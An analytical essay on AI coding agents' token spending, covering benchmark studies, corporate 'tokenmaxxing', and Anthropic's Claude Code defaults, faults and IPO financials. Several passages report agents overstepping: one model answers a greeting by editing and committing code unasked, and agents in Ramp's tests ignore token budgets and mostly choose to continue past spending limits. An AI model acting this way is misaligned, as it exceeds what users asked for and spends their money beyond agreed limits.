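There were 100 problems that no model solved, and the models generally used more tokens on these than on the problems they all solved. The increase was less than half a million tokens for the two GPT models and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably detect tasks they can't solve, so they keep searching and retrying. Customers on metered billing pay for the tokens used in these extra attempts.

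The incentive to sell more tokens doesn't explain these differences well. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tokens and so had similar reasons to train wasteful models, yet OpenAI's models used fewer tokens than Anthropic's. Anyone can host Kimi-K2, the model that used the most tokens, so its maker collects only part of the revenue from them.

### Predicting the bill

How hard a task looks gives a customer only a rough idea of the bill. Bai and colleagues compared token use on SWE-bench Verified with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each problem, and found only a modest link. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

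The agents couldn't predict their own token use much better. The researchers let each agent inspect the project and run commands, then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the problem, without actually fixing it. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Every model's forecasts were also too low overall, especially for input tokens.

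Predicting a task's cost can also be expensive. The prediction cost more than twice as much as the task itself for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *How are AI agents spending your tokens?*, calls this the fundamental obstacle to charging for agents by result (Smith, 2026). That may be too strong, because a seller with many similar jobs, such as Intercom with its customer-service conversations, only needs to know their average cost. Coding is a harder case, because the most expensive problem in the study used about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. At a fixed price per task, customers would have a reason to bring their most expensive problems and do the cheap ones some other way.

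### Agents that investigate a greeting

The software company Quesma tested how agents respond when there is almost nothing to do. It placed 14 models in a small project with one unsaved change and ran each model five times on each of three prompts, "Hi", "commit" and "WTF", for a total of 210 trials. The harness was Terminus-2, the default agent of a framework for running benchmarks.

The table gives the average number of tool calls for six of the models.

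| Model | "Hi" | "commit" | "WTF" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 7 | All runs failed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 | 5 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21 | 8 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 11 | 38 |

In one run, Sonnet 5 answered "Hi" with 33 tool calls. It read the project, searched the whole file system for a task, ran the program, edited the code, and committed the change. By contrast, every model completed "commit" in all five runs, so most of the excess came from unclear prompts.

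The tokens for a greeting cost between a fifth of a cent and 7 cents, but Quesma's author argues that the waiting costs more. Sonnet 5 took 49 seconds on average, which is worth about 78 cents of a developer's time at a salary of $120,000 a year, compared with 6 cents for its tokens. That assumes the developer does nothing else while waiting.

The average costs in Quesma's results add up to only about $7 across all the trials, but the company spent $88.58. It gives no average for models that failed every run, so the averages probably leave out failures. If so, most of the money may have gone on the 29 failed runs.

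Quesma's author mentions the incentive to sell more tokens but doesn't think anyone is padding the work deliberately, because competition and flat-rate plans discourage it. The author attributes the extra work to labs tuning their models for difficult benchmarks, where exploring helps, and giving too little attention to everyday work. Anthropic's own models ranged from 3 tool calls to 24, which also looks more like uneven training than a sales policy. The harness may have contributed, since a prompt in a benchmarking agent could reasonably be taken as a task. Quesma didn't test Claude Code or Codex.

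### Spending limits that an agent can lift

If agents waste tokens, an obvious remedy is to give them a budget. Ramp, which sells software for controlling business spending, tried this with GPT-5.4 in *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. The agent ran in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task.

Ramp first put a live counter in the agent's prompt and warned that the run would fail if it exceeded the budget. Across more than 14,000 messages from several families of models, no agent mentioned the budget, and neither spending nor success changed noticeably. Telling the agent that its score would fall as it used more tokens made no difference either. Ramp then added a tool for requesting more budget, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

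Next, Ramp made the agent choose between continuing and stopping when it reached the limit. The agent continued 97% of the time when approval was the default and it had to ask specifically to stop, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally.

The difference would matter more if the choice came up repeatedly. If an agent faced it every 50,000 tokens and decided independently each time, about 74 runs in 100 would get past ten limits in a row at 97%, compared with about 9 in 100 at 79%. Whoever writes that prompt therefore has a lot of influence over the bill, and in a vendor-built harness that person works for the company that sells the tokens.

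A high approval rate doesn't prove waste. An agent that stops halfway usually leaves the user with nothing, and 50,000 input tokens at $5 per million cost only 25 cents, which many users would pay for a reasonable chance of a finished task. But the agent approves without knowing what the tokens or the result are worth to the user, and stopping means failing its assigned task, so a limit that it can lift is a weak restraint on spending.

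Ramp also tried giving the decision to a separate model, which saw the task, the tokens used and a summary of the work so far. Half of the 100 test cases would have succeeded with more budget and half would have failed. Six models chose correctly between 49% and 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All six chose perfectly when Ramp told them each task's chance of success, so their difficulty was in estimating that chance from the work so far. When the prompt included wrong advice from a "colleague", five of the six scored 34% or less.

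These results support limits that software enforces from outside the agent. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that the online shopping company Shopify has such a limit. It cuts off an employee's access if their spending jumps within a day and restores it if the jump was deliberate. At the software company Salesforce, by contrast, engineers could exceed their monthly maximum by pressing a button.

### Staff who compete to use tokens

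Many of those Salesforce engineers had little reason to save tokens. The company showed them a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. One engineer told Gergely that colleagues asked the agents to build things unrelated to their jobs and checked one another's spending to stay slightly above average.

Silicon Valley calls this tokenmaxxing. The best-known case was at Meta, where an employee built a leaderboard named Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it tracked more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The leaderboard closed two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said the employee had decided to close it without being asked by the company.

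Gergely estimates that those 60 trillion tokens would cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, and probably over $100 million after discounts. Even the lower figure may be too high. The first estimate works out at about $15 per million tokens, but agents mostly reread cached text, which is far cheaper. According to Ramp data reported by Fortune (2026), the average price American businesses paid peaked in March at $1.15 per million tokens. At that price, the tokens would cost $69 million.

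It is unclear how much of this was waste. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that the leaderboard's top users produced throwaway work. One suspected that Meta wanted records of its staff's sessions to train its own coding model, in which case the spending had some use. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said his best engineer spent as much as his salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. Five times the output for twice the cost would be a bargain, but the claim is one executive's impression of one engineer.

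Other cases leave less doubt. A Microsoft engineer told Gergely about asking an agent questions the documentation already answered, and having it build features only to throw them away, to avoid looking like someone who used too little AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon staff ran trivial tasks to climb an internal ranking, although the company had told them token use wouldn't count in performance reviews. "You get the behavior that you create the incentive for," commented Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson.

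The sellers could benefit from this without changing a harness, but some of them encouraged it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing startups would do. Amazon is an unusual customer because it owns part of Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models, so some of the money its staff spend on Claude may come back to it.

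### When the bills arrived

By summer, many of the same companies were trying to reduce their token use. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), Uber used up its annual Claude Code budget in four months, and a senior executive saw no clear link between token use and more useful features for customers. SemiAnalysis reports that Uber then set a limit of $1,500 per employee per month and decided requests for more case by case. Amazon closed its leaderboard. In August, Moore (2026) reported in *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* that Microsoft had also introduced limits.

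Meta's internal AI costs were heading for billions of dollars in 2026, and The Information (2026) reported in June that the company planned to limit employees' AI use. According to The Decoder, Meta's employees and teams had been unable to see or control their own consumption.

Some of the excess came from a poor choice of model. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain, told the Associated Press that many users chose Anthropic's expensive Opus models for everything, including writing emails. Ramp's data suggest that businesses have since become more selective. The average price they paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September, and frontier models' share of use fell from about 53% to 45% between early August and September.

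These cuts show that managers thought the spending was too high, but not that the tokens were useless. A firm would have to compare its output before and after the limit to show that. Not every company is cutting back. SemiAnalysis estimated that the heaviest tenth of customers bring in most of the revenue, and saw very little risk that they would reduce their spending in 2026.

Much of the press coverage cites a survey of 951 companies by the consulting firm Bain. It found that 37% had aimed for cost savings of 11% to 20%, but nearly 40% of the companies that measured their results saved 10% or less. Even so, 90% planned to increase their budgets. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* presents the 40% figure as a share of all the companies surveyed, which overstates it slightly.

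The survey is weak evidence about tokens, because it asked about savings from automation in general, including older software that uses no language model. Companies most often named access to their own data as an obstacle. Most also still needed people to approve or supervise their agents, and only 7% ran fully autonomous ones. A company could miss its savings target for these reasons even with a perfectly efficient harness. Bain also sells advice on the problems it identified.

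DePillis notes in *What are companies getting for all that AI spending?* that nobody agrees on how many tokens a given task should take, so firms have trouble deciding how much use is reasonable. She cites Elisity, a security company that pays a flat rate for 150 users and estimates that paying by the token would cost four times as much. If its agents waste tokens within the plan's limits, the vendor bears most of the cost.

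### More code and a little more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides better evidence on results. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and combines public records with Microsoft's internal data on who used which AI tools. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

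The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents such as Claude Code work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on tasks alone. Coding activity, measured in commits (saved sets of changes), rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with all three. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions for people to use) by 30%.

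Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the gap between coding activity and releases. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves. The 30% therefore reflects only autocomplete, which raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents, which raised them by 20%. Those two kinds of tools increased coding activity by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

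The gap is widest for lines of code. Interactive agents increased these by 741%, but increased pull requests, in which developers submit changes for review, by only 65%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work that people still do, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. If reviewers can't keep up, the agent's code has to wait. A firm can therefore get little from its extra tokens even when the agent used no more than each task needed.

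The number of new apps grew in three of the four app marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The study couldn't measure quality directly and left out software that firms build for their own use, where much of the spending on agents goes.

It also didn't measure tokens, so it can't show whether the gains were worth the cost. A rough calculation suggests that they often were. A developer who earns $120,000 a year is paid $10,000 a month. If 20% more releases are worth 20% of that, the agent brings in $2,000 a month, at least eight times the $150 to $250 that Anthropic gives as the average cost of Claude Code. But the firms that use AI most heavily spend around $7,500 per employee per month, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026). The same gain would cover only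 about a quarter of that spending. Tokens may well be worth their price on average even if many of the last ones a firm buys aren't.

### Why heavy use is weak evidence about vendors

Models reopened the same files in a harness whose makers don't sell those models, and employees invented work to raise their token counts. Both produce large bills even when a vendor hasn't designed its harness to waste tokens, so a large bill is weak evidence that it has.

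Suppose someone thinks a vendor is equally likely to pad its harness or not. If customers complain of waste 95% of the time when a vendor pads and 80% of the time when it doesn't, hearing such complaints should raise the estimated probability of padding from 50% to only about 54%. Greater waste where the vendor profits from it would be more informative evidence, such as an agent using more tokens for metered customers than for subscribers doing the same work.

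The incentive could also lead to neglect, because a company that earns money from waste it didn't cause has less reason to remove it. Quesma's author doubts that anyone pads token use deliberately, but still complains that the labs aren't paying attention. How vendors change their harnesses, and how quickly they fix expensive faults, are better evidence of such neglect than token counts.

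## Changes to harness defaults and which way they moved token use

Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of Claude Code, so outsiders can often see when it changed a default and for which customers. In 2026 it made some changes that increased token use and others that reduced it, both for metered customers and for subscribers who stay within their allowance. If Anthropic had chosen these defaults based on billing, the changes would only have increased token use for metered customers and only reduced it for those subscribers.

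### Default effort, lowered and then raised

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Claude Code ran it at high reasoning effort by default. Some users complained that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that this used a lot of tokens. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) announced medium effort as the new default for subscribers on the Max and Team plans. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an Anthropic engineering post from April 2026, gives the reasons. In internal tests, medium effort made results slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it made usage limits last longer. The post has no token figures.

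Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, defended the change on Hacker News under the name bcherny. He wrote that Anthropic tries not to change users' settings for them but considered this change important, so it showed them a dialog where they could opt out.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. One developer replied to Cherny that they hadn't known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that fixing the problems took about a day. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions over its performance that spring. A senior AI executive at AMD called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

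On April 7, after 34 days, Anthropic began to reverse the change, which it now called "the wrong tradeoff". That day's changelog listed a return to high effort for customers with an API key (who pay by the token), customers of the cloud resellers, and the Team and Enterprise plans, but didn't mention the individual plans, Pro and Max. By the time of the engineering post, all users had high effort or, on the new Opus 4.7, a higher level called xhigh.

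This sequence partly fits Anthropic's billing incentives. Anthropic announced the saving for subscribers, whose computing it pays for, and restored high effort to metered customers before individual subscribers. But Team members, who pay a flat rate, also got high effort back on the first day. Customers with API keys had also been on medium effort until then, which presumably cost Anthropic some revenue.

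Before the reversal, Cherny had given a different reason for the order. He said Anthropic would test high effort for Team and Enterprise users so they could benefit from longer thinking, despite the extra tokens and delay. Individual subscribers reach their limits sooner, so treating them differently would make sense even if Anthropic gained nothing by it.

### Why defaults matter when users can change them

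Anyone unhappy with medium effort could have changed it with one command. Anthropic added startup notices and a visible effort selector to make this clearer, but most users kept the default. Some were probably satisfied with it, and others may not have noticed it or may have assumed Anthropic had chosen well. Many of them presumably also moved to high effort in April without asking for it.

If four in five users keep the default, and high effort uses 30% more tokens than medium, raising the default from medium to high would increase total token use by about 24% without any user changing a setting.

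Users may still prefer the more expensive setting. At a salary of $120,000, the developer's lost day cost about $480. Claude Code costs an average of $13 per developer per active day, according to Anthropic, so $480 would cover the extra cost of doubling token use for about 37 days. Users told Anthropic they would rather start with higher intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks. Subscribers have even more reason to prefer this, because higher effort costs them nothing extra until they reach a limit.

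Complaints may also push defaults towards higher token use. A developer who loses a day to bad code knows it and may post about it, but probably wouldn't notice paying a few cents too much in each of several hundred sessions. A vendor responding to feedback could therefore end up with expensive defaults without intending to sell more tokens.

### An instruction to write less

Anthropic describes Opus 4.7, released on April 16, as quite verbose. According to its engineering post, the verbosity makes the model smarter on hard problems but also produces more output tokens. Anthropic used training, interface changes and new instructions to make the model briefer, although a company that wanted to sell more output to metered customers could have left it as it was.

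One instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final reply to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had found no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, it ran broader evaluations and removed individual lines from the instructions to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20, after four days.

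The instruction went to both subscribers and metered customers, so it saved Anthropic computing on subscriptions but reduced its revenue from metered use. Its limits applied only to what the model wrote for the user to read, but they also made the model's code worse, which shows why a vendor might hesitate to remove tokens that look unnecessary.

### Costlier default models and longer conversations

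In mid-April, Opus 4.7 became the default model on the Max and Team Premium plans, while other customers had to choose it from a menu. Anthropic set it to xhigh effort the first time a user switched to it. By the end of May, according to Anthropic (2026), Opus 4.8 was the default for those two plans, pay-as-you-go Enterprise customers, and users of Anthropic's API.

The last two groups pay by the token, and Opus models cost more per token than Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet models. This is the clearest case of a default that raised metered customers' bills, at least for those who would otherwise have used a cheaper model. They also got a stronger model, and whether it was worth the higher bill depends on how much of their work needed it.

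Subscribers complained too. MCP Directory's *Claude Code Effort Levels Explained (2026)* describes a June 30 post whose author calculated that Claude Code had become five times more expensive, although the subscription price had not changed. MCP Directory blames two defaults that changed at the same time, with the model moving to Opus 4.8 and the effort level to high. But Max subscribers who had kept the defaults were already using Opus 4.7 at xhigh, so their effort setting went down a level in May. The levels may not mean the same thing on different models, and the extra use may have had another cause.

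A default can also move customers to a cheaper model. In November, Anthropic made Fable 5.2 the standard Fable model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. Pro and Max users who had saved Fable 5.1 as their choice moved to Fable 5.2 automatically.

The maximum length of a conversation also affects token use. On March 13, Anthropic made a million-token context window, which had previously cost extra, the default for Max, Team and Enterprise customers using Opus 4.6. A longer window lets a conversation grow much longer before Claude Code summarises it. At the illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, with cached tokens billed at a tenth of that, rereading the conversation costs 10 cents per turn at 200,000 tokens and 45 cents at 900,000.

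Some users need that much material in view, but others would have been better off with an earlier summary. Anthropic's customer guide explains how to make Claude Code summarise at 200,000 tokens again. The larger window uses up a subscriber's allowance faster, but Anthropic also stopped charging extra for it.

### Subagents and unattended runs

In May, Anthropic introduced dynamic workflows, in which Claude writes a script that divides a task among many subagents running in the background. Anthropic recommends them for jobs too large for one conversation, such as checking an entire codebase. Until this autumn, subagents normally ran at the main session's effort level. A setting added on October 31 lets users choose a different level for them. Since November 3, a subagent on a different model from the main session has used that model's effort level instead of the session's.

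Anthropic (2026) made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. In this mode, background safety checks replace the prompts that ask the user for permission. The agent can therefore work longer before anyone notices that it has gone wrong, but it also avoids waiting for an absent user while the cache expires. The net effect on tokens is unclear, though longer runs probably raise total use. These plans all charge a flat rate, so Anthropic bears much of the cost of any increase.

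Unattended work can also continue after it has stopped being useful. In March, Anthropic added a command that repeats an instruction at regular intervals. Its guide warns that every repetition is a full turn carrying the whole conversation. In loops that set their own pace, if the agent didn't schedule another turn, the loop used to schedule one as a fallback. Anthropic removed that fallback on November 6, so these loops now end when the agent doesn't schedule another turn.

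A harness's instructions can strongly affect token use. The coding company Cursor adds a markup to the labs' token prices, so it earns more when agents keep working. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Pike (2026) describes how his start-up's spending on agents reached $10,000 a week. He says the instructions in Cursor's cloud harness push the agent to continue until it strictly needs the user, and to upload unfinished work eagerly. His agents submitted intermediate changes about ten times as often as in sessions run by a person, and each submission set off automated tests and further checks by language models.

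People who start an agent in the cloud and close their laptops generally want it to keep going, and Pike agrees that these instructions have advantages. His company had also spent months automating more of its work. Within a couple of days, he and his co-founder cut spending sharply and kept most of the speed, so a large part of the use was worth less than it cost.

Pike offers an explanation for expensive designs that doesn't involve selling tokens. He quotes an OpenAI engineering post on running many agents at once, which says that when an agent gets something wrong, "the cost to us is near zero". Staff at the labs don't pay for tokens as customers do, so if they test a harness mainly on their own work, they may not notice a default that is too expensive for everyone else.

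### Cache lifetimes

As described earlier, the cache for the main conversation lasts an hour for subscribers within their allowance and five minutes for everyone else. The storage prices show how often a metered customer loses by the shorter default. At the rates for most Claude models, an hour's storage adds 0.75 times the input price for each token stored. If a five-minute cache expires, the server has to store the conversation again at 1.25 times the input price instead of reading it at 0.1 times, which adds 1.15 times the input price for each token in the conversation at that point. With one pause of between five minutes and an hour, the longer storage is cheaper if

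tokens in the conversation at the pause > (0.75 ÷ 1.15) × tokens at the end, or about 65%.

In the earlier thirty-turn example, the pause would make the longer storage cheaper only if it came just before the eighteenth request or later. Two such pauses would do so even if both came in the first half.

Many developers probably take breaks like that, but others don't. Artemonim, in *Long cache TTL for Claude models*, asked Cursor to offer one-hour storage for this reason. Cursor replied that it had tried longer storage in an experiment, and the storage charges cancelled out the savings on average. Since Cursor adds a markup to token prices, it had little reason to want a cheaper setting. Still, the result suggests five minutes is a defensible default for customers who pay by the token.

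Anthropic's cache defaults mostly match its financial incentives. When a subscriber's cache expires, Anthropic pays to process the text again, so it has a reason to store the text for longer. It charges metered customers for that processing. Subagents are an exception, because their cache lasts five minutes even on a subscription. Most subagents do one short job and finish, so longer storage would often go unused.

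Some subscribers saw the shorter lifetime for subagents as a sign that Anthropic was economising at their expense. recca0120 (2026), a developer who had studied his own logs, described the company's attitude as "save where we can". He also quoted Cherny telling The Register that five minutes was the "true default" and that only some subscriber sessions had the longer lifetime. In April, Anthropic added a setting that gives metered customers a one-hour lifetime, and later versions let users set the lifetime for subagents separately.

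### Faults that made sessions cost more

Faults in caching can raise costs more than any of these defaults. On March 10, Anthropic fixed a fault in the software kit that developers use to build their own agents on Claude Code. According to the changelog, the fix cut input costs by up to a factor of twelve. In the worst case, the fault had made the agent store nearly its whole conversation in the cache again on every request, and storing text there costs about twelve times as much as reading it.

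Another fault affected people with certain extensions who resumed a saved conversation. Their first request missed the cache even if the stored text hadn't expired. In a 78,000-token conversation, that request would cost about 49 cents instead of 4. A version released on March 5 introduced the fault, and releases on April 1 fixed it. The April 1 releases also fixed a fault that added the same instruction files to long sessions dozens of times. Another fix stopped Claude Code from repeatedly summarising a conversation that immediately filled up again.

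The best-documented fault began as an attempt to save tokens. A session that has been idle for over an hour has to process its whole conversation again, so from March 26 Anthropic removed the model's old reasoning after such breaks to make the request smaller. Claude Code should have done this once per break, but after the first one it kept removing earlier reasoning on every turn. The model became forgetful and repetitive, and the cache kept missing because each request no longer matched the stored text. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users' limits ran out faster than expected.

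The change had passed human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made the fault harder to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10, after 15 days. Opus 4.7 later found it when given the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits as compensation. Its post mentions no refund for Claude Code customers who paid by the token.

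This fault earned Anthropic extra revenue on metered accounts, but it also used extra computing on subscriptions and made the product worse for both, so it seems unlikely to have been a deliberate way to sell tokens. Neglect is harder to rule out. Caching faults kept appearing through the year, and Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.267 Major Updates* (2026) reports that eight of the 39 bug fixes in one September release were for discarded cache or reasoning. A fair test would compare how quickly Anthropic fixes faults that cost it money with how quickly it fixes faults that cost customers money, but this is difficult because the changelog seldom records when a fault began.

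### Features that save tokens

Anthropic has also made many changes that reduce token use. On models that support it, Claude Code now loads the descriptions of tools from outside services only when the model needs them. Leaving out 6,600 tokens of browser tool descriptions, for example, would save about 14 cents over the thirty-turn session, or 12% of its cached input cost. Other updates shortened subagents' reports and the text the model has to write to edit a file. Since February, Claude Code has moved tool results to a file when they exceed 50,000 characters, down from 100,000.

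Anthropic's documentation now describes a measure that helps subagents share a cache. When a workflow starts several subagents with the same opening text, Claude Code holds back all but the first for up to five seconds so that the others can read what the first one stored. This reduces Anthropic's revenue on metered accounts. Users had raised the problem in the discussion of Systima's measurements, where one commenter argued that Anthropic had no incentive to fix it and would surely have told customers if it had.

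Idle compaction has a more uneven effect. If a user leaves a conversation of at least 200,000 tokens, Claude Code can summarise it while it is still cached, then use the summary if the user returns after the cache has expired. At $5 per million input tokens with one-hour caching, reprocessing 200,000 tokens would cost $2.00. Writing a 2,000-token summary and restarting from it would cost about 37 cents, assuming an opening text of 20,000 tokens.

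This feature works only with the one-hour cache. Subscribers within their allowance have that cache by default, while metered customers have to turn it on, so Claude Code mostly offers the saving when Anthropic would otherwise pay for the processing. The restriction also makes practical sense, because with a five-minute cache Claude Code would have to write its summary within minutes, when many users are about to continue, and most summaries would go unused.

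Other additions give people more control over their spending. Administrators can now cap the effort level, and users can see how often their session reads from the cache and, sometimes, the reason for the last cache miss. Claude Code warns users before they switch models if the switch would make it reprocess the whole conversation. On the newest models, changing the effort level no longer clears the cache for subscribers and API customers. Until April 1, however, one of the usage reports left out subagents' tokens and so understated usage.

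At least one recent change probably raises token use. When the model reread an unchanged file, Claude Code used to send it a short note saying the file hadn't changed. Since November 3, it has sent the whole file. The changelog gives no reason. Bai and colleagues found that models often reread files, so the change could noticeably increase token use in some sessions. Resending the file could also help when a summary has replaced the text the model read earlier.

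In September, Anthropic held a public webinar on cheaper sessions, *Maximizing Value from Claude Code* (2026). It recommended switching to a larger model if the last one lacked the knowledge for a task, and raising the effort setting if it did too little work. The accompanying guide says that "Being efficient with tokens doesn't mean using fewer of them overall." That is reasonable advice for customers, and it also suits Anthropic. If each task takes 20% fewer tokens, Anthropic sells more tokens once customers do over 25% more tasks. Helping metered customers use fewer tokens per task is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is acting against its own interest.

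### How the changes compare with the billing

Most of these changes apply to every account, so the few that apply mainly to one form of billing are a better test. If subscribers stay within their allowance, as assumed in the table, Anthropic gains when they use less.

| Change in 2026 | Main customers affected | Effect on use or cost | Effect that billing predicts | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, March 4 | Max and Team subscribers | Lower | Lower | Yes |
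| Million-token context, March 13 | Mostly subscribers | Higher | Lower | No |
| High effort restored, April 7 | Mostly metered customers | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Opus 4.7 at xhigh effort, April | Max and Team Premium subscribers | Higher | Lower | No |
| Opus as default, by the end of May | Metered customers | Higher | Higher | Yes |
| Auto mode, August 14 | Subscribers | Probably higher | Lower | No |
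| Idle compaction, by October | Mostly subscribers | Lower | Lower | Yes |

Four of the seven changes match what Anthropic would gain from if most subscribers stayed within their allowance. Five would match if most subscribers went over it and bought credits, because Anthropic would then gain from heavier use. Seven cases are too few to distinguish either result from chance. But billing alone probably doesn't decide Anthropic's defaults, because the company repeatedly gave subscribers more reasoning and longer conversations than a seller that only wanted to save computing would have.

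These cases are also a selected sample. The effort and caching changes became well known because people complained about them, and a default that added 5% to everyone's bill might have gone unnoticed. Nearly all of the cases come from one company, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI sets the defaults in Codex. Some settings don't appear in a changelog. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, the company controls the cache lifetime of some helper requests on the server side.

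Even a careful user can misread what has changed. One analysis of session logs concluded that Claude's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February, before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Cherny replied that Claude Code had stopped showing the reasoning text, which also kept it out of the logs and probably affected the analysis. He added that since February 9 the model had set the length of its own thinking, which could have shortened the reasoning itself. The logs alone weren't enough to determine how much of the drop came from each change.

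Intent is even harder to establish. Anthropic gave detailed reasons for the three changes in its April post, but a company chooses which reasons to publish. Anthropic wrote that lower effort made Claude Code faster and made subscribers' usage limits last longer, but didn't discuss the computing time it saved. It also wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and the lower default didn't change the model itself. But Anthropic deliberately made the product reason less, although earlier tests had shown slightly worse results at lower effort.

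## Pricing changes, limits on rival harnesses and company filings

Whether Anthropic gains overall when Claude Code uses more tokens depends on how its customers pay. Outsiders could only guess at the mix of payment types until Anthropic filed an S-1 prospectus for its initial public offering in October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results on November 2. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83 each, enough to raise about $79 billion for the company before fees.

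### How Anthropic's customers pay

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile that draws on the filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts metered revenue for the first half of the year at $13.1 billion, about 80% of the total. Subtracting the first-half figures from the nine-month figures gives a metered share of about 78% for the third quarter.

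Nearly four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue therefore rises when customers use more tokens. But its harness controls only part of that use, because metered customers include companies that build Claude into their own software, where Claude Code's defaults have no effect. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Lauricella in *How Anthropic makes money* that Claude Code's sales had passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic's total revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code then made up very roughly an eighth of sales. Some of that came from subscriptions, and the share may have changed since.

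Most of the money also comes from customers large enough to check their bills. About 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over the past year and provided 74% of revenue, according to Sacra, while some 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. The five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or $1.7 billion each on average. If 5% of such a customer's tokens were unnecessary, the waste would cost it more than $80 million, enough to hire many engineers to look for it.

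Other large firms have less reason to examine their token use. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried (2026) reports that spending on Anthropic made up less than 0.1% of those companies' total expenses in the third quarter. Their finance directors have larger costs to review and may never ask whether an agent opened more files than it needed.

### What a token costs to serve

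The incentive argument also requires tokens to sell for more than they cost to produce. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $16.3 billion, so serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. In the simulations of *Test-Time Compute Games*, providers charged 25% above cost, so an extra dollar of token sales earned them 20 cents. At Anthropic's average serving cost, it would earn about 85 cents.

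The true figure is probably lower, because nearly half of first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount as revenue and records the clouds' share as a sales and marketing cost, so the $2.4 billion excludes that share. If the clouds kept 20% of the sales they handled, an illustrative rate, Anthropic's margin on a dollar of tokens would drop to about 75 cents. Before the filing, Rolfes had estimated a gross margin of 44%. At any of these margins, Anthropic would profit from an unneeded token on a metered account if it had the capacity to serve it.

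An average can't show whether every kind of token is profitable, because it combines metered customers with subscribers, and new output with discounted cached text, which may earn Anthropic much less.

Anthropic's overall profit margin is much smaller than its margin on tokens. In *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports an adjusted operating margin of 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. But operating costs include training future models, and that expense doesn't rise when a customer's agent takes an extra turn. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) calculates that total computing and infrastructure costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. By Sacra's figures, they rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

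### A shortage now and a great deal of capacity later

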